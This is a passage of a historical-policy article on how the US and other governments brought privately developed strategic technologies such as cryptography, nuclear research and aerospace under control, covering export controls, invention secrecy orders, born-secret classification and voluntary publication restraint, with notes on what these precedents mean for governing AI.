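# How governments have brought privately developed strategic technologies under control

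## Why governments end up regulating technology they did not build

A strategic technology is one whose possession or denial affects a state's military, intelligence or economic position. Examples include satellites, strong encryption, advanced computer chips and artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have long tried to control who may own such technologies, publish how they work or sell them abroad. Often they start only after companies, universities or many ordinary users already have the technology. Control that a state imposes at that stage is retrofitted control.

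Most of these technologies are also dual-use, meaning they have civilian uses as well as military or harmful ones. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Jade Leung's 2019 Oxford doctoral thesis on the politics of earlier technologies, cites an estimate that about 95 per cent of space technologies are dual-use. A rule that keeps a dual-use technology from a hostile army will usually keep it from some paying customers too, so its owners have a reason to resist.

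The atomic bomb was different because it had no private owner with a product to sell. The US government commissioned it, paid for it and ran the wartime project that built it. As Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021) explain in *AI Policy Levers*, a survey of the US government's legal tools, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about producing nuclear weapons "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment it exists, without an official having to decide case by case. They thought a similar law for AI very unlikely without a large rise in national security fears, partly because many lawyers would consider it unconstitutional.

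Ownership matters so much for an economic reason, which is that a private owner may not bear all the consequences of its decisions. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2020) score an asset by multiplying three factors: its importance to the economy or the military, the size of its externalities (the costs and benefits that fall on someone other than the firm or agency making the decision), and how far those externalities are rivalrous between nations. They call the third factor "nationalization", though it does not refer to a state takeover. Because the factors are multiplied, a score near zero on any of them makes the total low. Machine guns matter to every army, but suppliers are plentiful, so they need little attention from the top of government. Even nuclear weapons, which are strategic in the everyday sense, may score low if states have already internalised the externalities,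 Ding and Dafoe remark in a footnote, because the owner already has to reckon with the consequences. A chip maker, by contrast, keeps the revenue from a foreign sale, while most of any damage to national security falls on other people. Controls imposed on an existing private technology are largely an attempt to make the company take that damage into account.

### How the technology came to lie outside government

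Before the 1940s the US government did most of the work of arming itself and turned to private industry mainly in wartime. The Second World War changed that. By Leung's account, defence grew from 3 per cent of American GDP in the 1930s to roughly 40 per cent, and for years afterwards the firms that developed strategic technologies depended on the state for research money and sales. This dependence gave officials so much influence over the firms that they had little need of special laws to control them.

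The government's hold on technology weakened as private research funding grew. In 1960, American military research accounted for a third of all research and development spending in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By 1990, its share was a seventh. Within the United States, commercial funding of research had overtaken government funding by 1980. Firms were also becoming multinational. With customers and laboratories in many countries, they had less reason to treat Washington's interests as their own.

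Strategic technologies can emerge outside government in several ways. In the simplest case, a firm develops something for a market and its military value becomes clear later. Others come from university research, even when the state funds it. The state paid for much of the early work in biotechnology but left the scientists alone. Fischer and colleagues note that a National Science Foundation grant gives the government little influence over a project, whereas a classified defence project gives it a great deal. A state can also lose a monopoly without a leak, as happened in cryptography, the science of secret codes. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, had developed the subject in secret, but in the 1970s academics such as Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford independently worked out much of the modern field.

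The state can also build a system itself, with private users and makers coming later. Satellite navigation served the military before civilians found uses for it, and once civilians depend on such a system, withdrawing it becomes expensive. Rocket and satellite companies grew capable enough that NASA and the Department of Defense began leasing capacity from them.

Technologies tend to follow a mix of these routes. The Pentagon's research agency paid for early AI work at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, mostly without conditions, and companies became the main funders decades later. Leung reports that Amazon spent $16.1 billion on research and development in 2017 and Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $13.9 billion, while the 2019 federal budget included $5.3 billion for autonomous and unmanned systems. The comparison is rough because the company figures cover research of every kind, but it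 gives an idea of how far funding had shifted to companies.

### What a state can take hold of

To regulate a technology such as encryption or AI, an agency has to control specific knowledge, goods, services, firms or money.

Officials can restrict the spread of knowledge by classifying it, forbidding an inventor to disclose a patent application, or asking researchers to submit papers for screening before publication. They can stop goods at the border by requiring an export licence. For a service, they can require an operating licence or, where the state itself provides the service, give civilians a degraded version. They can order a firm to supply what national defence needs, block a foreign buyer from acquiring the firm, or, in the extreme case, take it over. Governments also have procurement leverage, the influence they gain over a supplier by buying, or refusing to buy, its products.

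Fischer and colleagues ranked ten such tools by how likely the US government was to use them on AI for national security, counting only existing legal powers. Research funding came first, followed by limits on foreign investment and by export controls, all in use by 2021. Secrecy orders, screening of papers and compulsory supply under the Defense Production Act of 1950 ranked much lower, and born-secret classification came last. Tools that spend money or work at the border ranked above those that reach into a private laboratory or company at home. The ranking was a judgement, and they warned that Congress could grant much wider powers in a crisis.

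### The basic legal terms

Classification is a legal order to keep information secret and share it only with people the government has vetted and cleared. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels based on the harm disclosure could do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official who classifies information must also set a date for the classification to end. The default is ten years and the maximum is 25, with exceptions for human sources and for the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

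The most important condition for private technology is that officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. A contractor or grant-holder who comes up with something that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. The classification order ordinarily does not cover an engineer who works out the same thing on a company's own money. Officials also may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security, or classify anything to restrain competition. Other laws cover some of what the order leaves out. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, for example, applies to patent applications.

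The US Munitions List, one of the two main US export control lists, covers military items. Its entries for guns and armament in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, include howitzers, mortars and grenade launchers. Whether an item is listed can depend as much on who paid for it as on what it is. A large-calibre gun still in development is listed if the Department of Defense funds it, unless the contract identifies it as meant for both civil and military use.

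The dual-use list, formally the Commerce Control List, covers goods, software and know-how with ordinary commercial uses. The University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* gives its ten categories, which include electronics, computers, lasers, navigation, and telecommunications together with information security. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs these controls. Despite the list's name, the regulations can apply to any item, dual-use or not, that warrants control and that no other agency exclusively controls, according to the bureau's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*.

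An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item, or knowledge of it, to a foreign country or person. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. This provision exempts object code, the compiled form that machines run and people cannot easily read. Boston College's *Key Definitions* mentions oral briefings, demonstrations and site visits as ways of making a deemed export of non-public information. If an engineer has given up one citizenship and taken another, the rules for dual-use technology treat the export as going only to the newer country, while the rules for munitions treat it as going to both. In practice, export rules like these restrict who may work on what at a university or AI company that recruits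 worldwide.

An operating licence permits its holder to run a system under conditions that continue to apply after the government grants the licence. Unlike an export licence, which governs a transfer, it keeps the regulator involved for as long as the system runs. This is useful when nobody can tell in advance what the system will be used for.

### Leung's model of states, firms and researchers

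Leung looks for a pattern in the politics of "strategic general purpose technologies", the thesis's term for technologies with many applications, vast potential economic value and a substantial effect on national security. The model has three actors. The state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from the technology's risks. Firms want profit. Researchers want to pursue their research, preferably in the open. These goals stay fixed over a technology's life, but who has the means to pursue them changes.

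At first the state funds the work, because it is too uncertain for private investors. Researchers make the advances, and their interests mostly match the state's. Then commercial products appear, and firms take over both funding and innovation. As markets become global, military uses and the potential for misuse become obvious. In the last phase a few large firms dominate, and tension with the state rises, typically after a conspicuous failure or abuse. By then the state can no longer match the firms at building the technology, but its power to legislate has become more useful because there are now specific products and companies to regulate.

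In Leung's account, governments regulate technology they did not build because they need firms' products but also have reason to stop the firms selling those products to rivals. Leung expects the dependence and the conflict to grow together. Relations with researchers also cool, because state money matters less to researchers and officials grow more nervous about what they publish.

Leung tests the model on three American cases:

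| | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | State defence programmes | Civilian research with public funding | Secret NSA work, then independent university research |
| Main fear behind later controls | China's rise | Bioterrorism | Foreign espionage and cyber threats |
| Government as customer | Essential | Minor | Minor |
| State's dependence on commercial technology | Grew | Grew | Grew |
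| Conflict with firms over spreading the technology | Grew | Grew | Grew |
| Conflict with researchers over spreading knowledge | Did not arise | Grew | Grew |
| Public backlash against firms that sold to the state | Did not arise | Did not arise | Grew |

The central prediction, about states and firms, holds in every column. Aerospace fits the model least. Leung explains that aerospace firms could rarely survive without government contracts, so the state had far more power over them than over a software company. The predictions about public opinion did poorly. A consumer brand such as Apple had to care what its customers thought of its dealings with the government, whereas less visible service providers cooperated readily.

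The case studies' good fit with Leung's model is not an independent test of it, because they helped to shape it. Leung says the model came partly from existing literature and partly from general intuition, and that the case studies prompted refinements. AI comes closer to an independent test, because the thesis predicted in 2019 that the state would turn to export controls, that some AI firms would sell to the military while others refused, and that researchers' influence would fade. Leung also expected export controls to have limited effect on AI software, because they had done so badly at containing cryptography. The government's role in AI is still unsettled. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

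### Five questions to ask of any control

Leung's model is mainly about when states and firms will come into conflict. Whether a given control then works is a separate problem, and "works" can mean several things, which five questions help to distinguish.

1. Did the holders comply? Some controls have the force of law behind them and others rest on a request, and people can evade the first kind and honour the second.
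2. Did the control deny adversaries the capability? Every American firm may obey an export ban while a foreign competitor sells the same product. The usual term for this problem is foreign availability, the extent to which buyers can get the item from suppliers outside the state's reach.
3. How long did it last? A few years' delay may be all that officials wanted, so a short life does not by itself mean failure.
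4. What did it cost? Lost sales are the obvious item. Ding and Dafoe point to a less obvious one, which is that export restrictions can slow a country's own innovation when it is trying to outrun a rival.
5. What replaced it? Officials may drop a control because the technology has stopped mattering, or because they have found a narrower rule or a commercial arrangement that gets them most of what they were after.

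## Secrecy orders on private inventions and research

Two American statutes cover private information that the ordinary classification rules do not. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to any invention whose owner seeks a patent, and the Atomic Energy Act covers certain nuclear information regardless of who produces it.

The state could use the patent system to control private inventions because an applicant has to describe an invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make it, and the government sees that description before the public does. Congress first let the Patent Office keep applications secret in 1917, for wartime only, and revived the power in the 1940s. Nestor explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026) that the coming peace treaty with Japan would have ended the orders then in force, and that Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951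 partly to prevent that. The House Committee on Government Operations complained in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) that Congress had never given a rationale for keeping inventions secret in peacetime.

### From application to compensation

US patent examiners compare each application with a classified list of sensitive subjects that the defence agencies supply. Americans generally have to file at home first, so they cannot easily avoid this review by applying abroad. The most recent version of the list that outsiders can read dates from 1971 and includes chemical warfare agents, solar photovoltaic generators and inflatable boats. Researchers obtained the 2009 version, but officials had blacked out nearly all of it.

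If an application matches the list, the office refers it to the agencies concerned. In the 1979 fiscal year the office received 107,409 applications, referred 4,829 and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of those 243 applications, 200 arrived with classification markings, mostly because government agencies or their contractors had filed them. The screening occupies a few dozen of the office's 10,000 or so employees, according to a former patents commissioner's court declaration reported in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025).

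A private invention is subject to a secrecy order if the head of a defence agency thinks disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". If the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency head need only think that disclosure might be detrimental. In both cases, the Patent Office must issue the order once the agency head has made that determination, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025).

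The House committee thought this standard so subjective that its meaning could vary over time and between agencies, and gave ship paint as an example. In 1950 a Navy lawyer testified that a patent application for the Navy's anti-fouling paint would deserve a secrecy order. The Navy later developed another anti-fouling paint, patented it without a secrecy order and licensed it to 24 firms.

An order stops the patent office from granting a patent and forbids the inventor, and anyone else who knows of the invention, to disclose it. The order covers the subject matter, so it still applies if the inventor withdraws the application. Wilful disclosure carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The office may also treat the invention as abandoned, which, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, forfeits any claim for compensation. Some orders are looser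 and mainly stop the inventor from sending technical data abroad without an export licence.

Each order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it any number of times. The national emergency that President Truman proclaimed in 1950 kept orders in force without annual review until March 1979. One application filed in 1933 had been under an order since 1947. An order could also outlast the reason for it. The Air Force declassified a company's radar-absorbing tiles in September 1970, but the order on the patent application stayed in force until February 1975.

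An inventor can ask the Patent Office to lift a secrecy order and, if that fails, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Between 1958 and 1980, only three appeals reached the Commerce Department. All three orders ended before the Secretary ruled, so the appeals did not show what argument would succeed.

Under the Act, inventors can also claim compensation for harm from the order and for any use the government makes of the invention. They can apply once the office finds the invention patentable. If they cannot agree on a full settlement with the agency, it may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. The House committee called this right "more illusory than real". It counted 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders that the armed services' patent board had requested. The department had denied ten and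 settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued.

The main obstacle to compensation is proving a loss. An inventor needs evidence of a market, but the order forbids showing the invention to potential customers. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), a court accepted that lost financing and lost licences could support a claim, but after a trial the inventor got nothing because the evidence of damage was speculative. Fischer and colleagues found a rare payment to private inventors, a lump sum of $63,000 in a case against the Air Force.

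David Pelton Moore, who had invented a rubber-based explosive, applied for a patent in 1955 while negotiating with the United Mine Workers, who were interested in financing production. A secrecy order came in March 1956 and lasted about a year. Moore told Congress that the order had ended the union's interest.

Orders on private inventors are uncommon, as figures from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show:

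| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

The patent attorney Steve Hansen reports in *Your patent sucks* (2026) that 6,543 secrecy orders were in force in fiscal 2025 and that 18 new ones were imposed on private inventors. The Patent Office receives about 600,000 applications a year. New orders rose sharply in 2024, mostly because of the Navy and the Air Force. The NSA, which caused the best-known disputes over the Act, requested only two new orders in the five years Hansen's figures cover.

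### The Davida and Nicolai orders

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, designed a device for enciphering computer data. The university's patent foundation applied for a patent on it in October 1977. On 21 April 1978, Davida, the foundation and a graduate student received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. The order did not explain the danger, how long the secrecy would last or how to appeal.

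The secret was hard to keep at a university. Davida first heard of the order by telephone while several students waited within earshot. The order required him to name the people who had received the technical report, but a departmental secretary might already have sent it to anyone who asked. He worried that he would have to prove that any leak had come from someone else.

The chancellor protested to the National Science Foundation, which had funded the research, and newspapers reported the story. The Patent Office withdrew the order in June. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the order a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had requested it, and the agency had no internal procedure for challenging them. Inman had a higher-level committee review the case, and it found the order unwarranted because the material had already been published.

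The order may have had another legal flaw. The House committee read the Act as allowing only the agency with a property interest in an invention to request a secrecy order. Under that reading, if the National Science Foundation's grant gave the foundation such an interest, the NSA had no right to request the order. Congress and the courts had never settled how large an interest was needed.

The other order, issued at about the same time, covered a voice scrambler for telephones and radios invented by Carl Nicolai and colleagues. This time Inman made the decision personally. According to an internal NSA history, quoted by a reader of Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), both the agency's research directorate and its communications security staff opposed secrecy. One senior official noted that so many similar systems were already public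 that it was "too late to try to close the door". But the operations directorate considered the scrambler dangerous, and Inman chose to err on the side of national security.

Nicolai accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy and sought as much publicity as possible. The Patent Office lifted the order in October 1978, and the inventors received their patent in February 1980. Inman later complained that the order had helped the inventors sell the device, because customers could infer that anything the NSA wanted to suppress must be good.

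In both cases the NSA was trying to suppress techniques that were already public, and the inventors were willing to fight. Inman blamed inattentive officials and thought the law was sound, but acknowledged how little it covered. He said the question of a secrecy order would never have arisen if Davida had published in an academic journal instead of seeking a patent. Inman wanted powers over cryptography like those the government had over atomic energy, but the NSA got a voluntary review of researchers' papers.

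### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act uses the term Restricted Data for information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the special nuclear material that fuels them, or using that material to generate energy. This information is restricted from the moment it is created until the government removes it from the category. It is therefore called "born classified" or "born secret", though neither phrase appears in the statute. Unlike the Invention Secrecy Act, the law does not depend on a patent application. Officials have long applied it even to people who have no government funding and have never seen a secret document.

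The Act has no formal system for reviewing articles before publication. The government relies on the threat of heavy criminal penalties and its power to seek an injunction. It has applied the doctrine to privately developed ideas in three well-known cases, with very different results.

KMS Fusion, a company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, set out around 1970 to produce fusion energy by compressing pellets of hydrogen fuel with lasers. The company paid for the work itself, but the physics overlaps with that of the hydrogen bomb, and KMS's leading physicist, Keith Brueckner, had been a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission treated the company's ideas as Restricted Data. It eventually let KMS continue under government security rules, and in May 1974 the company produced fusion neutrons from a laser-compressed pellet.

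KMS complied, and secrecy did not stop the research. The restrictions probably kept little from the Soviet Union, whose physicists were already publishing on laser fusion. The commission also had a conflict of interest, because it was regulating KMS while its own laboratory at Livermore pursued the same idea. KMS came to depend on government contracts. In the 1990s, the government declassified most of the field.

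Silex Systems, a private Australian company, developed SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. Enrichment raises the proportion of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, so the same process can make reactor fuel or, taken further, material for a bomb. In June 2001 the US Department of Energy announced that it was classifying certain privately generated information about SILEX as Restricted Data.

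An American statute could not by itself force Silex, a Sydney company, to keep its work secret. But the United States and Australia had signed an agreement in 1999 on sharing and protecting the technology, and Silex wanted American partners and customers. Secrecy was a condition of entering that market. Silex then developed the process with American firms under government security rules, so in this case classification and commercial development were compatible. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether secrecy has kept the method from other countries.

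The third case began in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to run an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued, and on 26 March a federal judge, Robert Warren, issued a preliminary injunction against publication. Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide.

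The injunction delayed the article by several months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. The magazine had spent about $250,000 on lawyers. Under a settlement in September 1980, the government released about 95 per cent of the court papers it had kept secret.

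Under the same legal doctrine, the government secured cooperation from KMS and Silex but had to fight Morland and *The Progressive* in court, because only the two companies needed something from it. KMS could not build a fusion business in open conflict with the agency that controlled nuclear research, and Silex needed access to the American nuclear industry. The government lost the court battle in practice as soon as someone else published.

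### Rediscovery and the publication loophole

A secrecy order binds people who know a secret but doesn't stop others from working it out. The clearest example is public-key cryptography, although in that case the secret belonged to a government from the start. The technique lets two people communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974.

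GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997, but Diffie and Hellman published the idea in 1976. A year later, three researchers at MIT devised RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. The academics received the credit and the patents. Although GCHQ's staff complied fully for more than two decades, the secrecy gave Britain a lead of only a few years.

The easiest way for private inventors to get around the Invention Secrecy Act is to publish first. American law gives them a grace period, so they can disclose an invention and apply for a patent months later, when a secrecy order can no longer recall the information. Nestor argues that the America Invents Act, whose main patent reforms took effect in 2013, made the problem worse by widening the exceptions that allow this, especially for disclosures abroad. Nestor would narrow the exceptions for sensitive inventions and give inventors better warning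 of which subjects are sensitive.

A company can also avoid the Act by never applying for a patent. Fischer and colleagues ranked secrecy orders low for AI in 2021, partly because researchers published so quickly and openly. Leading AI companies have since become more guarded about their methods, but patent examiners never see methods that a company keeps as trade secrets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the Act as a precedent for restricting AI research, but the Act is a precedent for silencing only those private inventors who have first submitted their work to the government.

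Suppression can also draw attention to a secret. The Patent Office's screening list is classified partly because it would show foreign governments which subjects worry the United States. When the government sued to block Morland's article, it publicly revealed that the article was accurate enough to be worth stopping. A secrecy order works best when nobody knows about it, so it is weak against anyone willing to go to the press.

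### The untested free-speech question

American courts are very reluctant to let the government block publication in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such a restraint. A secrecy order is also a restraint on speech in advance, but officials impose it without asking a judge.

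The House Committee on Government Operations found in 1980 that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate or considered whether the Invention Secrecy Act violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government had also never prosecuted anyone for violating an order. A Justice Department witness told the committee that the government could prohibit disclosure under a properly drafted criminal statute if the danger was great enough. Without a statute or an extraordinary danger, the witness said, the government might have no remedy against someone who had no contract or other special relationship with it.

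Inventors still rarely challenge secrecy orders in court. According to Nestor, the government can invoke state secrets while an order is in force to limit what a court may examine. Once the order ends, the inventor may lose standing to sue because there is no longer a restriction to lift. Nestor proposes letting inventors bring the free-speech claim after the order ends. At present, their main remedy is compensation. In *Hornback v. United States* (1994), a federal appeals court held that the Invention Secrecy Act's own compensation procedure was the only route for claims over a secrecy order.

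The government has also tended to back down before a court could rule. It withdrew the orders on Davida and Nicolai within months, and it dropped the case against *The Progressive* before the appeals court decided. As a result, no court has definitively ruled on whether the Atomic Energy Act's control over private ideas is constitutional. This uncertainty helps the government in one respect, because inventors and editors must risk prison to find out whether the government has the power it claims.

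### Judging a tool whose successes are secret

The publicly known cases are a biased sample. Davida and Nicolai became famous because they protested, and *The Progressive* because it fought in court. An order leaves almost no public trace when an inventor quietly obeys it or when it keeps a foreign laboratory from learning of the invention. The known cases therefore make secrecy orders look less effective than they are. They also leave out any order that suppressed a harmless invention for decades without anyone complaining.

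Official statistics count secrecy orders but don't describe the inventions. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that the real scope of invention secrecy is unknown because the government does not release its current criteria for the orders. Researchers can in principle trace inventions after their orders end, but this is laborious and misses inventions that are still secret.

The Second World War offers better evidence, because the Patent Office lifted orders on more than 11,000 applications when the war ended. Researchers could then study the orders that had held as well as those that had failed. Gross (2023), in *Management Science*, found that the orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. But affected companies moved their patenting away from the restricted fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy also restricted commercial use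 of the inventions and slowed later work based on them. These drawbacks are an argument for leaving some technologies open, as the American military did with the transistor in 1948.

The wartime result may not hold in peacetime. The wartime orders lasted only a few years, and inventors had an obvious reason to cooperate. Peacetime orders can last for decades, and nobody outside the government can repeat the study on the roughly 6,500 now in force.

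## Agreements by researchers to hold back results

A researcher who publishes without seeking a patent is beyond the reach of a secrecy order. To keep the result private, somebody has to persuade the researcher, or the journal, to wait. Any such agreement has to settle who sees a paper first, who decides whether it appears, and what happens if someone refuses. Four schemes, two for nuclear physics and one each for cryptography and influenza research, handled these points differently:

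| Scheme | What went to whom | Who decided | If someone refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's fission plan, 1939 | Papers to journals as usual, and copies to friendly laboratories | Each laboratory, by mutual promise | The others had little reason to keep waiting |
| Breit's fission committee, 1940 | Papers to a committee of physicists before publication | The committee, with journal editors' support | No legal penalty, but editors could hold the paper |
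| NSA cryptography review, 1981 | Manuscripts to the NSA and a journal at the same time | The author, after hearing the NSA's objections | The author could publish anyway |
| H5N1 influenza review, 2011–12 | Two manuscripts, already with journals, to a US advisory board | Authors and editors, after government advice | No penalty for ignoring the advice, but possible prosecution under Dutch export law |

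### Nuclear fission, 1939 and 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, worried about nuclear bombs before anyone knew how to make one. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the physicists' letters and interviews, Szilard proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists considered secrecy alien to science.

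In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them, a process called fission. If each split released enough new neutrons, the result could be a chain reaction and possibly a bomb. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group. In a memoir published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered urging physicists in England, France and America not to publish if they detected such neutrons. According to Weart, the letter was more tentative, and Szilard promised to cable if colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

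Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted a majority decision and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay the Columbia papers. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French a complete plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed, though he doubted it could work.

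Joliot, who believed in open science, refused. His group doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They thought private copies would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An erroneous American press release had meanwhile given the impression that the Washington group had already announced their discovery. After Joliot's refusal, the senior physicist at Columbia judged secrecy hopeless, and the American papers went to print.

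In April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It prompted German physicists to write to two government ministries and a British physicist to warn his government. Official research followed in both countries.

Once war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while Americans continued. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. He later recalled using it as leverage, with Albert Einstein warning officials that it would be published if the government took no interest. At a meeting of the government's uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

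Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, found a way to hold back fission results through the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. Weart dates the plan to around the start of June 1940, while Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the bomb project, puts Breit's proposal in April. As chairman of a subcommittee on uranium, Breit wrote to journal editors and asked them to send fission papers to the committee before publication. Members reviewed the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and withheld the rest, which were to circulate among a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled publication of all American fission research.

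Szilard and Columbia had already kept two especially valuable results from publication before the committee was fully at work. In one, Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

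The other result was a prediction by Louis Turner at Princeton that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay his paper by implying that an official secrecy effort already existed. But in June the *Physical Review* published a letter describing the first step of Turner's process, from two Berkeley physicists who had not noticed its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Breit win support. The journal did not print the paper announcing plutonium's discovery until months after the bombing of Nagasaki, according to an article quoted in karvind's *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld* on the technology site Slashdot.

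A sudden stop in publication can also reveal secret work. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak published a paper in the *Physical Review* that should have interested hundreds of colleagues, but the bookseller Ptak writes that it became publicly "invisible". According to the usual account, Flerov noticed in 1942 that Western journals no longer carried fission research, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies were also reporting on Allied work, so the letter's influence is hard to judge.

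### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Forty years later the NSA wanted university cryptographers to show similar restraint, but most of them saw no wartime need for it. The agency's first contacts with them had gone badly. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting alone, warned an engineering society that presenting papers at a symposium might break arms export law. The society went ahead, and professors presented some graduate students' papers so that their universities would provide legal backing. The 1978 secrecy orders on two private inventions brought more bad publicity.

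The NSA also tried to influence research through grants. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how the agency objected in 1980 to two proposals before the National Science Foundation, from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest. The foundation funded both. Adleman's award letter required him to give notice of any potentially classifiable results and to wait up to sixty days while officials reviewed them. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to the wording, partly because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts. It negotiated a different version.

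The NSA was concerned that open research could help foreign governments adopt codes it could not break, or alert them to weaknesses in the codes they already used. Open research could also endanger American codes, which stay in service for a long time. Some encoding equipment still in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War.

In 1980 the American Council on Education, a body representing universities, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered making authors submit every cryptography paper to the agency. They rejected this partly because they lacked the security clearances needed to judge how much secrecy was necessary, and partly because they thought researchers would cooperate more willingly with a voluntary system.

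Under the system they recommended, the NSA would consult the technical societies on which subjects to cover and then invite authors to send in manuscripts. It would return each manuscript promptly and explain, as far as it could, any change, deletion or delay it requested. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers would have to take part or accept the outcome.

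George Davida, who had received one of the 1978 secrecy orders, was the only member to dissent. He doubted that anyone could reliably separate basic research from knowledge directly useful in real systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found national security problems in only two, which it resolved with the authors to everyone's satisfaction. But it still worried that a "blockbuster" reporting a radical breakthrough might be published despite the reviews, because journals received papers at the same time as the agency. It expected this risk to grow as private companies drew more researchers into the field.

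Wallerstein thought the arrangement would be hard to copy. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, most of them colleagues, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency understood the subject and used it daily. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the wider study Wallerstein contributed to concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American security.

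The scheme seems to have faded as the field grew. In August 1989 the *New York Times* reported that someone had circulated a paper on codes despite government objections. MDWiki's *George Davida* quotes Davida's comment in that report that the NSA had "bullied the academic community".

### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011 two teams with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported that they had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a model for people. H5N1 had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it but did not pass easily between humans. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*.

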